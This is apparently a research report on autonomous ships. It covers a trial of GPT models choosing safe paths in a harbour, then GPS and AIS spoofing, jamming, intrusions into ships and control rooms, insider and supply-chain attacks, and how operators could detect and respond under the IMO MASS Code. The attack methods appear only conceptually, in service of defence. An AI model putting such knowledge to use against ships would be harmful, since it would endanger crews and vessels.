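GPT-5 at its most thorough setting scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds per answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds, so the longer wait improved the score only slightly. Most models did well on fires and signs, but the best score for the diver's flag was only 0.62. Models often mistook the flag for an ordinary buoy. Some still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, which sounds sensible, but an operator reading that advice would not know that people might be in the water.

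Choosing a path proved harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people per scene marked which options they found acceptable and which was best, and a path counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent agreed. The researchers took the majority of each model's three answers and compared it with simple rules:

| Method | Acceptable choice | Among the best choices | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
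| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 68% | 48% | 16 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 60% | 40% | 7 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 38% | 6 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

Even the best method made an unacceptable choice in about a third of the scenes. Its lead over the simple rules is uncertain, because with only 40 scenes its true rate of acceptable choices could plausibly lie between 52 and 80 per cent. GPT-4.1 described the scenes well but chose no better than a boat that always holds position. People found holding position acceptable in fewer than half of the scenes, even for a small, slow boat in a sheltered harbour.

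For the ten fires, the researchers simulated how each choice would change the boat's distance from the flames. After a minute, GPT-5's choices had moved the boat an average of 3.5 metres farther away, while keeping the same course had brought it 4.3 metres closer. GPT-5's results ranged from 19.5 metres farther away to 0.9 metres closer, so the average depends heavily on a few good choices. The simulation assumed that the fire stayed in one place.

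#### Five runs in a real harbour

Christensen and colleagues then tried the whole sequence five times on the water, with a diver's flag on a blue buoy. A person raised the alert by hand, and GPT-5 took about 30 seconds to choose a path. In the run they describe in detail, it recognised the flag and steered to the left of the buoy. All five operators took control from shore and docked the boat safely. None had steered a boat remotely before, and three had never driven one.

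Several operators weren't sure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. An operator who is wrong about this might wait for the boat to turn, or might steer against a manoeuvre already under way. A permanent label showing who is steering would be a simple remedy. These operators also found the software's explanations too long to read under pressure and wanted the hazard and the planned path marked on the camera picture.

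The trial shows that the parts can work together, but it did not test whether the system would have detected the flag by itself. In a separate test, a faster monitor compared short descriptions of new pictures with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. It detected all ten artificial hazards and raised false alerts for about 4 of 100 ordinary pictures. The monitor checks a picture every one or two seconds, so at that rate it would raise one or two false alerts per minute, probably in clusters. That would be too many for a ROC with several ships to handle.

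### From a small boat to a cargo ship

The experiments assumed that the boat started from rest, and it moved at only one knot. A container ship at 10 knots would travel more than its own length in the 30 seconds the model needed. Christensen and colleagues recommend a model that answers in under ten seconds and reassesses the situation repeatedly, which their boat did not do. They also suggest adding radar and other sensors, because the camera covers only the view ahead and they did not test it at night or in rain. Newer models may recognise more hazards, but they would still need the data from those sensors.

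The design is based on the 2024 draft of the Code. Under II/8.4.2 of the adopted Code, fallback actions should be predefined and testable. A flag state might accept a fixed set of manoeuvres for the model to choose from, but the choice is difficult to test because the model can give different answers to the same picture. For now, the safest use of the model is probably to have it explain the hazard to the operator while a conventional system chooses the manoeuvre. A wrong explanation could still mislead the operator, but the model would not be controlling the ship.

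The model in the trial also ran on a remote server, reached over the internet. If the boat loses its connection, it can't reach the model and holds position, even if that is unsuitable. Christensen and colleagues propose testing smaller models that could run on board. A ship would need such a model before it could rely on the system after losing its connection.

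## How could an outsider take or disturb control of a ship?

Designers of fallback states mostly plan for breakdowns and lost links, which software can usually detect. An attacker can cause the same failures deliberately, but can also leave every indicator looking normal while the ship heads for a reef. An unauthorised control attempt is any attempt by someone without authority to steer, stop or mislead a ship. The electronic methods fall into three groups:

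- Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise, so the receiver loses it.
- Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that the receiver accepts as genuine.
- Intrusion gives someone access to the computers on the ship or ashore, where they can alter commands, data or software.

If the position signal disappears, the ship's software can detect the loss and start the fallback. If the signal is false, the software may calculate that the ship is still within its operational envelope and not start the fallback. An intruder with enough access could switch the fallback off.

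The incidents below all involved conventional ships with crews aboard. They are good evidence of what attackers can reach on modern ships, but only indirect evidence of how an autonomous ship would cope.

### Where a ship is exposed

A remote operator and a crew aboard would notice different things:

| Exposed part | What the remote operator would see | Would a crew aboard notice sooner? |
|---|---|---|
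| Satellite positioning | An alarm if the signal is lost; a sudden jump or a plausible wrong position if it is false | Often, near land and in clear weather; much less often on the open sea |
| Ship identification signals | Vessels on the chart that don't exist, or real ones in the wrong place | Yes, if the sea is visibly empty |
| Command link | Frozen pictures, or a turn she did not order | They would feel the turn at once, but might think she had ordered it |
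| Remote operations centre (ROC) | Locked screens, or commands from a colleague's account | Only when the ship behaves oddly |
| Software suppliers | Perhaps nothing until an altered update takes effect, possibly on several ships at once | Yes, if an engine sounds or feels wrong |
| Insiders | Ordinary activity by someone with a valid password | Perhaps, unless the insider is one of them |

Another advantage of having a crew is that somebody can walk to the engine room or the steering gear and work the machinery from there if the bridge computers are unreliable.

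### False positions

Signals from positioning satellites such as GPS are very weak when they reach a ship, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. In 2013, University of Texas researchers tried this on the yacht White Rose of Drachs in the Mediterranean. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025) reports that they took control of the $80 million yacht and changed its path by about 100 metres.

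"Took control" overstates what the researchers did, because they never touched the rudder. Their false signals made the yacht appear to be off its route, so the crew steered to correct an error that did not exist. An autonomous navigation system that relied on the same signals would do the same. A deviation of 100 metres hardly matters on the open sea, but in a fairway it could put the imagined container ship aground. The researchers were aboard the yacht with their equipment, so the test did not establish how easily someone could do this from a distance.

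On 10 May 2025, the MSC Antonia, a conventional container ship 304 metres long, ran aground while sailing from Sudan to Jeddah. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that two companies that analyse ship-tracking data, Pole Star Global and Windward, blamed GPS interference. Pole Star calls it jamming, but describes fake signals that the receiver took for real ones, which is spoofing. According to *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025), the ship's broadcast position jumped repeatedly and at one point was some 80 kilometres inland.

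These data show which positions the ship broadcast, but not what the officers saw or whether they checked the radar. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that officers who rely on an electronic chart may see no sign of an error. It also notes that MSC, the shipping company, has not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause. An officer whose chart shows the ship in the desert would know that the position is wrong, but would find it harder to work out the right one quickly, close to a shoal. Spoofing probably contributed to the grounding, but only evidence from the bridge could show how much.

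Interference was common in the area at the time. Schuler writes that UKMTO, a British office that passes warnings to merchant ships, had received several reports from the Red Sea the day before. Windward counted more than 180 affected vessels there in the first three months of 2025. It found that the average false jump had grown from 600 to 6,300 kilometres since the previous quarter, though a large jump is easier to notice than a small one. Ships also reported interference in the Baltic Sea and around the Strait of Hormuz in 2025.

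A ship's receiver may give no warning that its position is wrong. *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*, a blog post, reports that in June 2017 more than 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk appeared to be at an inland airport, and that their receivers still rated the position as accurate.

MSCIO (2025), a European Union naval centre that advises merchant shipping, suggested that ships in affected parts of the Red Sea consider non-electronic navigation. For example, an officer can take a compass bearing on a lighthouse, but an uncrewed ship has nobody to do this. Its radar and cameras could instead measure the distance to the coast, if the designers have included this function and the coast is within range.

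Arnaoot proposes comparing the satellite position with that of an inertial navigation system, which works out the ship's position from its movements, without an outside signal. This comparison would expose a jump of 80 kilometres immediately. But inertial systems drift by 0.1 to 1.0 nautical miles per hour, according to a study he cites. After an hour, even a good one could be 185 metres out, more than the shift in the yacht test.

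### False ships and blocked commands

Ships broadcast their identity and position in AIS messages, which normally contain no proof of who sent them. An attacker could broadcast messages from a vessel that doesn't exist, and a ship with a false position reading will unintentionally mislead everyone around it. An autonomous ship might then turn to avoid a nonexistent vessel and move into the path of another ship.

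Ignoring every AIS vessel without a matching radar echo would also be dangerous, because a small wooden boat may have a working AIS transmitter and hardly any echo. In daylight, a camera could show whether the vessel is there. At night or in fog, the software should treat it as real and call the operator, even though this will cause some false alerts.

False messages would also undermine the warnings a ship sends during a fallback. If anyone can broadcast "no contact with control centre" in another ship's name, officers nearby have less reason to believe it. Under the IMO's May 2026 standard for VDES, a newer radio system for exchanging data between ships, the equipment should be able to authenticate AIS messages, but ships with older equipment will still send messages that nobody can verify.

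The command link is different, because the company controls both ends and can encrypt it. Under III/17.2.10 of the MASS Code, the ship and the ROC should ensure that data arrive unaltered and come from authorised, authenticated sources. Outsiders with a transmitter should therefore find it very hard to send a valid order to the rudder. They could still jam the link, because encryption doesn't prevent interference from blocking the signal.

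A jammed link looks like any other dropout to the operator. The ship goes through its normal fallback, which may be what the attacker wants. In the earlier busy strait example, anyone who knew the plan could choose when the container ship slowed down and predict where it would anchor. The company therefore has a reason to restrict access to the detailed fallback table, although the vessel traffic service needs enough of it to help.

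### Inside the ship's computers

IMO's *Guidelines on Maritime Cyber Risk Management* (2026) distinguish information technology, which handles data such as crew records, from operational technology, which monitors or controls physical processes such as the running of the engine. Intruders often enter through information technology because it is connected to the internet. The danger to navigation depends largely on whether they can then reach the operational technology.

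Two conventional tankers recently raised this question. US Coast Guard and FBI teams boarded the VL Prosperity, a 333-metre oil tanker, on 21 August 2026 and the gas carrier Kohaku three days later. Both were on their way to Texas. Accounts of what happened on the larger ship differ considerably:

| Source | Claim about the VL Prosperity |
|---|---|
| Mehr, an Iranian news agency, citing an unnamed crew member | Near Gibraltar on 7 August, attackers reduced the engine's cooling, raised its speed and interfered with its fuel; communications failed for 30 hours |
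| Rear Admiral Grable, head of the Coast Guard's cyber command | Investigators found malicious activity, but no evidence that the ship had become unsafe to navigate when they boarded it |
| Coast Guard and FBI, on both ships | No reports of operational disruption or physical danger to the crews |

CBS News' *Coast Guard, FBI boarded Texas-bound commercial oil tanker to investigate cyberattack* calls the Iranian reports unconfirmed. In CBS News' *Coast Guard and FBI boarded 2 energy tankers due to cyberattacks*, Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, says the details are technically realistic. This is weak support because anyone who understood ship engines could have invented realistic details.

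*Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain on 5 October, goes further than the official statements. According to unnamed US officials, investigators have evidence that hackers accessed the propulsion system of a supertanker as it approached Texas. The description fits the VL Prosperity.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. An intruder may be able to read engine data without being able to change the engine's speed, and the boarding took place two weeks after the alleged attack. A named official confirmed the intrusion, so it is well established. The report of access to the propulsion system is credible but comes from anonymous officials, and the claim that anyone manipulated the engine comes from one unnamed crew member quoted by Iranian media. PortNews' *US probes tanker cyberattacks as threat watch widens to nearly 20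 ships* adds that several other ships were targeted in late August, with no indication that attackers took control of them.

Engineers on board would probably hear an engine speeding up before a remote operator saw a reason to look at its data, but they might not recognise the cause. The blog post on the tankers describes a third ship, the Vivit Africa LNG, whose crew told a trade publication that attackers had interfered with its cargo systems. The Italian coast guard said only that the master had reported a malfunction and that nobody could identify the cause.

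### Insiders, suppliers and the control room

Someone aboard can help an attacker get into a ship's systems. In December 2025, the Italian company GNV found a remote access trojan, malware that lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere, on its conventional passenger ferry Fantastic. After a warning from Italy, French police arrested two crew members in the port of Sète and released one, a Bulgarian, without charge. CNews' *«Il aurait pu diriger le navire à distance»* (2025) reports that the other, a Latvian, is in custody, and that a judicial investigation is examining whether an organised group attacked the ferry's data systems to serve a foreign power.

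SecurityWeek reports that French prosecutors think the software could have taken control of the ferry's computers. It is much less clear whether it could have steered the ferry. The Maritime Executive's *Crewmember Arrested for Planting "Foreign" Malware on Italian Ferry* (2025) notes that GNV did not say whether the malware was on business, passenger or control systems. The French interior minister said "We don't know" when a broadcaster asked him whether the aim was to hijack the ship.

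The ferry sailed again after technical checks. In TRT World's *Malware on ferry triggers espionage alarm in France*, the Latvian's lawyer expects the case to prove less worrying than it first seemed. The investigation has since grown. Decode39's *Russian-linked hackers, hidden devices and Italian ferries* describes small concealed computers and a second Latvian sailor whom police stopped in Naples. BAQ.kz's *В Европе расследуют возможную кибератаку на пассажирские паромы* (2026) relays a Euronews report that investigators suspect several Latvians of installing such devices for money. One has admitted taking part, but investigators have reached no final conclusions.

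Removing the crew would remove this opportunity, but not the risk from insiders. Technicians and port workers would still come aboard, with fewer people there to check what they plugged in. Remote operators would also become insiders, with access to several ships from one desk. II/12.4.2.4 of the Code includes remote operators among the human factors that a ship's security assessment should consider.

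An outsider could also reach a ship through its suppliers, because the ship's computers normally accept their updates as legitimate. The blog post describes the malware NotPetya, which spread in 2017 through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It disabled the office systems of the shipping company Maersk for days and cost it up to $300 million. Maersk's ships kept sailing because their crews did not need the office to steer. If the same malware had disabled a ROC, every ship under its remote control would have needed a fallback at once.

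An intruder who quietly took over an operator's account in a ROC could do more harm than one who shut the whole centre down. The ship would receive correctly encrypted orders from an authorised source, so there would be no technical reason to reject them. Other operators might notice an unexpected change of course, but only if they were watching that ship.

Arnaoot suggests defending against altered updates with a second, simpler controller that monitors the main one, cuts its power if it behaves dangerously, and takes the ship to a safe place. Technicians could update this backup only through a physical port on board, so a remote attacker could not alter both. However, someone would have to visit every ship to correct a mistake in the backup's software, so known faults might remain for months.

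### What the rules require

The IMO revised its cyber guidelines on 28 May 2026. The new version, MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.4, lists remote control systems and autonomous ships among the systems that may need protection. It replaces Rev.3, which the MASS Code cites, but the Code's reference allows for amendments.

The guidelines divide the work into six continuous activities: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The IMO lists minimum controls for each, several of which address the weaknesses in the cases above. Companies should keep an inventory of the digital systems aboard, which could help a crew recognise a device that doesn't belong there. They should block unauthorised removable media, give every user a separate login, and change all default passwords. Networks for operational technology should be separate from office networks, so that a malicious email attachment can't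 give access to the engine. Companies should also have a policy on supplier security for critical systems.

These are recommendations, despite the word "minimum", but a 2017 resolution, MSC.428(98), gives them some indirect force. It states that a company's approved safety management system should take cyber risk into account, according to *The Guidelines on Cyber Security Onboard Ships* (2018) by BIMCO and other shipping associations. An inspector can therefore ask how the company manages the risk, but can't insist on a particular control merely because it is recommended.

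Classification societies go further for new ships. Their international association, IACS, has two sets of requirements, UR E26 and UR E27. *Understanding IMO MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.3* (2025), a blog post on the earlier guidelines, describes both as mandatory for newly contracted vessels.

| Instrument | What it covers | Which ships it binds |
|---|---|---|
| IMO cyber guidelines | How the company manages cyber risk | None directly; recommended for ships generally |
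| UR E26 | The ship as a whole, including its network zones, detection of incidents and recovery | Ships in its scope contracted for construction from 1 July 2024, if an IACS member classes them |
| UR E27 | Individual systems and equipment, including logins, malware protection and event records | Equipment for the same ships |
| MASS Code | Cyber risks of autonomous and remote functions, including the ROC | None while it is voluntary, unless a flag state makes it a condition |

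The contract-date cut-off excludes most of the present fleet. The VL Prosperity dates from 2015 and the Kohaku from 2023, so neither had to meet E26. An older ship converted to remote control may also be exempt, even though the conversion adds new connections to its machinery. A flag state can close this gap when it approves the ship under the Code, whose footnotes refer to both E26 and E27.

The IACS requirements also concern ships and their equipment, whereas an attacker might prefer to target the ROC. Under the Code, a ROC should be secure against unauthorised access (III/18.2.2), and the risk assessment for the whole operation should include cyber incidents (II/7.8). The ship should be at least as secure as a conventional one (II/12.3.2), though the tanker cases suggest that this is a modest standard.

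### Does remote operation raise the risk?

There are good reasons to expect remote operation to make a ship more vulnerable to attack. Unlike a conventional ship, a remotely operated ship must accept steering and engine orders from outside. One remote operations centre can give an attacker access to several ships, and fewer people are aboard to notice an attack or work the machinery by hand. IACS's *Proposed improvements to MSC-FAL.1/Circ.3/Rev.2* (2024) links the industry's growing vulnerability to digitalisation and connectivity, and remote operation involves more of both.

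But the tankers were connected too, and they had full crews aboard and no ROC. If hackers did reach a tanker's propulsion system, then the controls of conventional ships are already less isolated than many people assume, and remote operation adds less exposure than it seems to. A ship designed for remote control may even have better authentication than an older ship whose owner added internet connections one at a time.

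Incident counts can't yet show how the risk to autonomous ships compares with the risk to other ships. US agencies were tracking threats to nearly 20 ships in a world fleet of tens of thousands, and companies may have missed or not reported other attacks. There are far too few autonomous ships for a comparison. Even if 20 of them sailed for a year without an attack, the risk could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent per ship per year. A useful comparison would need many more autonomous ships, and companies would have to report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

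The evidence that remote operation makes attacks more frequent is therefore weak. There is a stronger case that it makes some attacks more harmful, although this is based on how the ships work and not on recorded accidents. If someone jammed the satellite link of the imagined container ship while it was under remote control in a fairway, the operator could no longer steer it, whereas the crew of a conventional ship would lose their internet connection but could keep steering.

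## How should ship and operators respond to an unauthorised control attempt?

When operators suspect that an impostor is commanding a ship, they can stop the commands within seconds by cutting the control link, but this can also leave the ship in a fairway with nobody able to steer it. A company therefore has to plan how to cut the link and what the ship does next as one procedure.

Chapter 12 of the MASS Code covers security. It adds to the ISPS Code, the existing international security rules for ships and ports, under which a ship has a security plan. The chapter's most detailed provision on responding to an attack is II/12.4.3, which applies when an attacker has compromised a remote operations centre (ROC).

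### When the ship can't trust its control room

According to iTrust, SUTD's *Guidelines for Cyber Risk Management in Autonomous Shipping* (2023), an intrusion into one system, such as a shore control centre, can spread to others. Under II/12.4.3, IMO expects the ship security plan to provide for these steps:

1. Detect the breach early.
2. Isolate the ROC through a separate mechanism that safely shuts down its communications and control.
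3. Put the ship into a predefined fallback state until it has a secure connection to a secure ROC, or let another location assume control. That location may be the ship itself.
4. Reconnect the original ROC only after ensuring and validating its security.

Early detection matters because companies can't quickly repair every weakness. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) puts the working life of industrial control systems on ships at 15 to 20 years, which makes them difficult to fix and upgrade. Attackers can stop or restart the small computers that run machinery, bypass their logins or feed them false commands. Intrusion detection software looks for signs of these attacks in network traffic.

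Such software has less evidence to work with if the intruder uses a valid account, because each message looks normal. Unusual account behaviour may be a better clue, such as activity at a desk whose operator has gone home or orders to a ship that nobody is working on.

The isolating mechanism has to be separate because an intruder who controls the ROC's servers could block a shutdown order that passes through them. The company could give a duty officer outside the ROC a device with its own satellite channel and encryption keys. Anyone who steals that device could force the ship into a fallback, so it needs protection too. Even so, one authorised person should be able to isolate a ROC, because a mistaken isolation will usually cause only a delay. Reconnecting it should take two people, since a mistake at that point could return the ship to the attacker.

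Another ROC can take over during an attack only if it is already approved for that ship and has free operators. If the compromised ROC was overseeing six ships and the backup has two operators available, they should probably start with the ships in confined waters while the others remain in fallback.

### Cutting off commands without losing contact

Under II/12.4.3, the company should be able to shut down communications with a compromised ROC. Under II/12.6, communication with the ship should continue during and after a security event. A ship with more than one channel can meet both provisions. It can refuse all commands from the suspect ROC and keep reporting its position and condition to the backup ROC and the vessel traffic service.

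The ship should also give outside responders enough information to work safely. A tug crew approaching an uncrewed ship, for example, needs to know whether its engine might start. Designers should ensure that a foreseeable attack on one communication system does not disable all the others.

If the ship loses all communication after an attack, it should enter a suitable fallback state and be able to stay there until secure communications and control return. The Code sets no time limit, and making a control room secure again could take days. A ship holding position with its thrusters may run short of fuel or meet a storm before then. The company should therefore record how long each fallback can last and what comes next, such as sending a crew out by boat.

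II/12.5 also calls for means to detect intruders on board and physical attacks during the voyage. On an uncrewed ship, pirates could steer using the same manual controls that a rescue crew would need. The company could keep these controls locked and have the backup ROC unlock them, but it would need another way to unlock them if the link fails.

### Only one place in control

The rule that only one place can control the ship at a time (III/18.2.5) prevents two operators from giving contradictory orders. It also makes an intruder at a second desk easier to notice, because the intruder has to take control from the real operator and the displays should show the change. However, an intruder inside the ROC's network might falsify the display there, so the ship should keep its own record of who is in control and also send it to the backup ROC.

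In a planned transfer, one operator gives up control and the other accepts it. A compromised ROC may not cooperate, but under the Code, transfers should be safe and secure even during an emergency at the ROC. The ship therefore needs a way to transfer control without the first ROC's consent. If the backup ROC could force a transfer alone, an attacker who broke into it could seize every ship it covers. A forced transfer should need approval from the backup ROC and from someone outside both centres.

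Transfers of control can be dangerous even without an attacker. In *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* (2025), Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones recall the collision between the destroyer USS John S McCain and the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The destroyer's crew thought they had lost steering and mishandled the controls during a transfer. The destroyer veered off course, and sailors died in the collision.

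A remote operator can't physically see who is steering, so after a forced transfer she should give a small rudder order and check that the ship responds before she relies on having control. The software should keep steering until she has done so, because under III/18.2.5 a transfer should involve no loss of control.

### Can an override be both immediate and secure?

Suppose the ship's software misses a wooden boat that the operator can see on the camera feed. Under III/16.5, she should be able to take control immediately. If she first has to find a password or wait for a colleague, the ship may hit the boat. But an intruder could cause a collision by sending the same order, and under III/17.2.10 the ship should accept data only from authorised, authenticated sources.

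The two clauses are easier to reconcile if the company treats taking control separately from the orders that follow. "Immediately" applies to taking control, and only from places where people can control navigation, so the company can check the operator's identity before an emergency. The Code doesn't require the ship to carry out every later order unchecked. Under III/16.4.3, a system for remote navigation should even have a means of preventing groundings.

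A company has four main ways to check commands, each with a different cost in a real emergency:

| Design | What it can stop | What can get past it | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong authentication in advance | Outsiders, or someone with only a stolen password | An insider, or an intruder using an open session | Almost none, unless the operator has to log in again |
| A second person's approval | One stolen account or one dishonest operator | Two stolen accounts, or an approver who agrees without looking | From about 20 seconds to several minutes |
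| Plausibility checks aboard | Orders that lead to a visible or charted danger | Harmful orders that look reasonable, or dangers missing from the chart | The ship may refuse an unusual order that is correct |
| A short delay | Orders that somebody notices and cancels | Any order, if nobody is watching | The whole delay, every time |

#### Authentication in advance

At the start of her watch, the operator could log in with a password and a key card, which would tie her session to one desk. The override button there would then work without another login. If the session expired after ten minutes of inactivity, as sessions on office systems often do, she might have to log in again during an emergency before she could use the override. A better design would keep the session open while her card is in the desk and lock it when she removes it.

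The ship also has to check each message. A digital signature lets it verify who sent a command and whether anyone has altered it. Every command needs a serial number or timestamp as well, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order to turn to port and send it again an hour later.

*A Trustable Architecture over Blockchain to Facilitate Maritime Administration for MASS Systems* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists this "replay attack" among likely threats. The paper is about trust between machines, rather than an operator's trust in the ship during a takeover. The researchers propose that ships, control centres and maritime authorities record their trust in one another on a blockchain, a shared record that no participant can alter alone. A ship could then assess a control centre it has never dealt with. They simulated a network with unreliable connections to show that the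 idea is feasible, and describe how control could pass between centres after an unexpected event.

Hamilton, Matellini and Chang (2026), in *Investigation of Blockchain for Cybersecurity in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, also consider blockchain promising. The benefit seems small for control of a single ship, though, because the ship already has a short list of approved ROCs and could store their digital certificates on board. A blockchain would not expose a stolen account either, since its real owner would have a good record. Wang and colleagues also warn that attackers might give a trustworthy participant a bad reputation, which could make a ship distrust its own ROC.

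#### A second person's approval

The Code already requires one such approval. The master must approve the voyage plan, so an operator who is not the master can't send the ship to another port alone. The chapters on security, navigation and remote operation do not require similar approval for dangerous commands in general.

A second approver might need about as long to judge an order as an operator needs to take over, which is around 20 seconds or more in the studies cited by Wróbel and colleagues. In the harbour example, where the limit is 108 seconds, approval after 20 seconds would be in time, but two minutes would be too long. On a night watch, there may be nobody to ask. Approval is better suited to commands that are rarely urgent, such as installing software at sea, changing the fallback table or switching off collision avoidance.

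#### Plausibility checks aboard

Before obeying an order, the ship can plot the new course on its chart and check it against its draught, the tide and nearby traffic. This takes a computer very little time and doesn't depend on who sent the order. But the result is only as reliable as the ship's position estimate. If the satellite and inertial positions disagree, Arnaoot proposes that the software choose the one that better fits the ship's last position, speed and heading. A false position that shifts slowly might still pass this test.

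Arnaoot's own design shows how hard this conflict is to resolve. His separate backup controller is meant to protect the ship even from an attacker who has breached every other defence. But he also wants remote operators to be able to "disengage any onboard control" if they think it is acting wrongly. If that includes the backup, someone impersonating an operator could switch it off. Disabling the backup should therefore require someone on board, or two people in different places.

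#### A short delay

A delay is useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as dropping the anchor over a pipeline. Under the Code, fire-extinguishing systems should similarly give a warning on board before they activate, so that people can get out. A delay is much harder to justify for steering. A 30-second delay would use 28 per cent of the time available in the harbour example, but only 6 per cent of the eight minutes in the open-sea example.

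### A valid account steers towards shallow water

Software is steering the container ship along a coast at 12 knots while a remote operator supervises. While the operator is busy with another ship, an intruder inside the ROC's network uses her open session to take control and order a new course. That course leads to a shoal two nautical miles ahead, and the ship must start turning away at least half a mile before the shoal to stay clear of it. These figures are invented.

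Time for checking = (distance to the shoal − distance needed to turn away) ÷ speed

The ship has 1.5 miles to spare, and at 12 knots that takes seven and a half minutes. The order is therefore dangerous, but not yet. The ship can obey at first and still check it:

| Time | What the ship does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Verifies the signature and serial number, finds no traffic in the way, hands over control and starts the turn | The intruder appears to be the operator |
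| 2 seconds | Confirms its position by radar, finds the shoal on the chart and sets a limit half a mile before it | Nobody has noticed yet |
| 5 seconds | Alerts the operator's desk, the master and, over a separate channel, the backup ROC | The master sees a countdown to the limit |
| 40 seconds | Records an acknowledgement from the operator's desk but keeps the limit | The intruder has tried to silence the alert |
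| 90 seconds | Continues on the new course | The master reaches the operator, who says she gave no such order |
| 2 minutes | Rejects further commands from the ROC and steers back to its approved route, if traffic allows | The master triggers the separate isolating mechanism |
| 10 minutes | Waits in open water, in its fallback state | The backup ROC studies the situation before taking control |

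The ship starts the turn because the order could be genuine. If the operator had been avoiding a wooden boat, a refusal could have caused a collision. Starting the turn gives her the immediate control she needs, and she can return to the old course long before the ship reaches the shoal.

The alert has to reach the master and the backup ROC as well as the operator, because the intruder can acknowledge it at the operator's desk. The ship should not treat an acknowledgement as proof that an authorised operator has seen the alert.

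If nobody intervenes within seven and a half minutes, the software should turn the ship away from the shoal instead of continuing. This limits the override, so the concept of operations should describe the limit and every operator should know about it. This response also has a basis in III/16.4.4 of the Code, under which the ship should follow its route within predefined limits and alert the master if it needs to leave the plan.

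A master may occasionally want to run a ship aground, for example to stop it from sinking in deep water. In that case, the master and one person outside the ROC should be able to remove the limit together. If the ROC is suspect, two approvals from inside it are not enough, because the intruder may be using both accounts. If nobody outside can be reached, the limit would block an order that could have saved the ship. The company has to decide whether that is less likely than an attack using two stolen accounts.

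The method also needs time. If the shoal were only 0.6 miles away, the ship would have 30 seconds before it had to turn, too little for the master to find out what was happening. In a narrow fairway, the software would have to reject the order almost at once, which would increase the risk of rejecting a correct one. This is another reason to keep a crew aboard in such waters, since someone on the bridge can see both the shoal and the boat.

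### Who may restore control?

The Code does not specify who should validate a ROC after an attack. The master is responsible for the ship at all times, but shouldn't make this decision alone, because the attacker may have used the master's own account. The technicians who repaired the system are also poor judges of whether they missed something. The company could divide the work as follows:

1. Technicians copy the logs before they clean the computers, so that they don't destroy the evidence. The ROC should already keep its data in tamper-proof storage (III/18.2.2).
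2. They find out how the intruder got in and close that route. The company then cancels every login and encryption key that the intruder could have copied, and issues new ones in person.
3. A security specialist who was not involved in the repair tests the ROC. At first, it receives data from the ship but can't send commands, and the specialist compares its pictures with those at the backup.
4. The master in charge at the backup and a company officer outside both centres approve the transfer. The ship checks both approvals and records them.

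The company should also inform the flag state, which may have to decide whether the ROC's certificate is still valid. If the flag state withdraws the certificate, under II/5.6.2 it should review the effect on the ship's own certificate and on the other certificates it has issued for that ROC. A ship might therefore be safe to operate from the backup while its usual control room remains closed.

If the master is in the compromised ROC, isolating the ROC also leaves them unable to give the ship orders. The security plan should name a replacement at the backup and specify when responsibility passes to them. The backup shouldn't hurry to take the ship out of the fallback, which gives the new master time to understand the situation before acting.

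### False alarms and forced stops

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that software checks each of six ships once a minute, or about 3.15 million times a year in total. One real attack occurs each year, and the software has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. These are assumptions, not results from a particular product:

| False alarms per check | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
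|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,150 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 32 | 3% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 | 22% |

A detector with one false alarm in 1,000 checks would interrupt the ROC almost nine times a day, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. Even at one in 100,000, about 97 per cent of alarms would be false, so a single alarm is a poor reason to cut the link.

Under the Code's fire chapter, the means of detecting a fire and the means of confirming it should be independent (III/20.2.4). Chapter 12 calls for detecting attacks but has no similar provision for confirming them. A company could add one modelled on the fire chapter. After the first alarm, the ship would keep accepting normal steering orders but refuse software updates and changes to its safety limits. It would isolate the ROC after a second, independent sign of an attack, such as an order the operator denies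 giving. If an order threatened immediate danger, the ship would isolate the ROC without waiting for the second sign.

An attacker can force a ship into a fallback by jamming the link, and might also do so by setting off the intrusion alarm. Repeated false alarms could also lead operators to turn off the detector before the real attack.

Having more than one independent fallback (II/8.4.4) helps here too. Where piracy is a risk, continuing at normal speed towards a patrolled area may be safer than anchoring, provided the software can still avoid traffic. The ship could also choose between several approved waiting areas, making its destination harder for an attacker to predict. It should report its choice to the vessel traffic service over a secure channel. Each option would still be predefined and testable, as II/8.4.2 requires.

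None of this fully prevents forced stops. Reacting to every sign of interference makes a ship easier to stop, but ignoring interference makes it easier to hijack. The ship has time to wait for confirmation on the open sea, but not when it is under remote control in a fairway.

### Practising the response

Under II/12.4.2, remote operators should take part in the training, drills and exercises that the ISPS Code requires. Palbar Misas and colleagues describe existing procedures and exercises for conventional ships. One procedure uses a flow chart to lead the crew either back to normal operation or into a reduced mode. Researchers have also used a bridge simulator to observe how experienced mariners respond to false positions, ransomware and jammed rudder controls.

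These exercises don't transfer directly to a ROC. A crew can look out of the window or try the manual steering, whereas a remote operator depends on data that the attacker may have changed. Palbar Misas and colleagues interviewed 76 people from across the industry to find out what training remote operators need. Interviews can identify skills missing from current courses, but only exercises can show whether training helps operators respond faster or more accurately.

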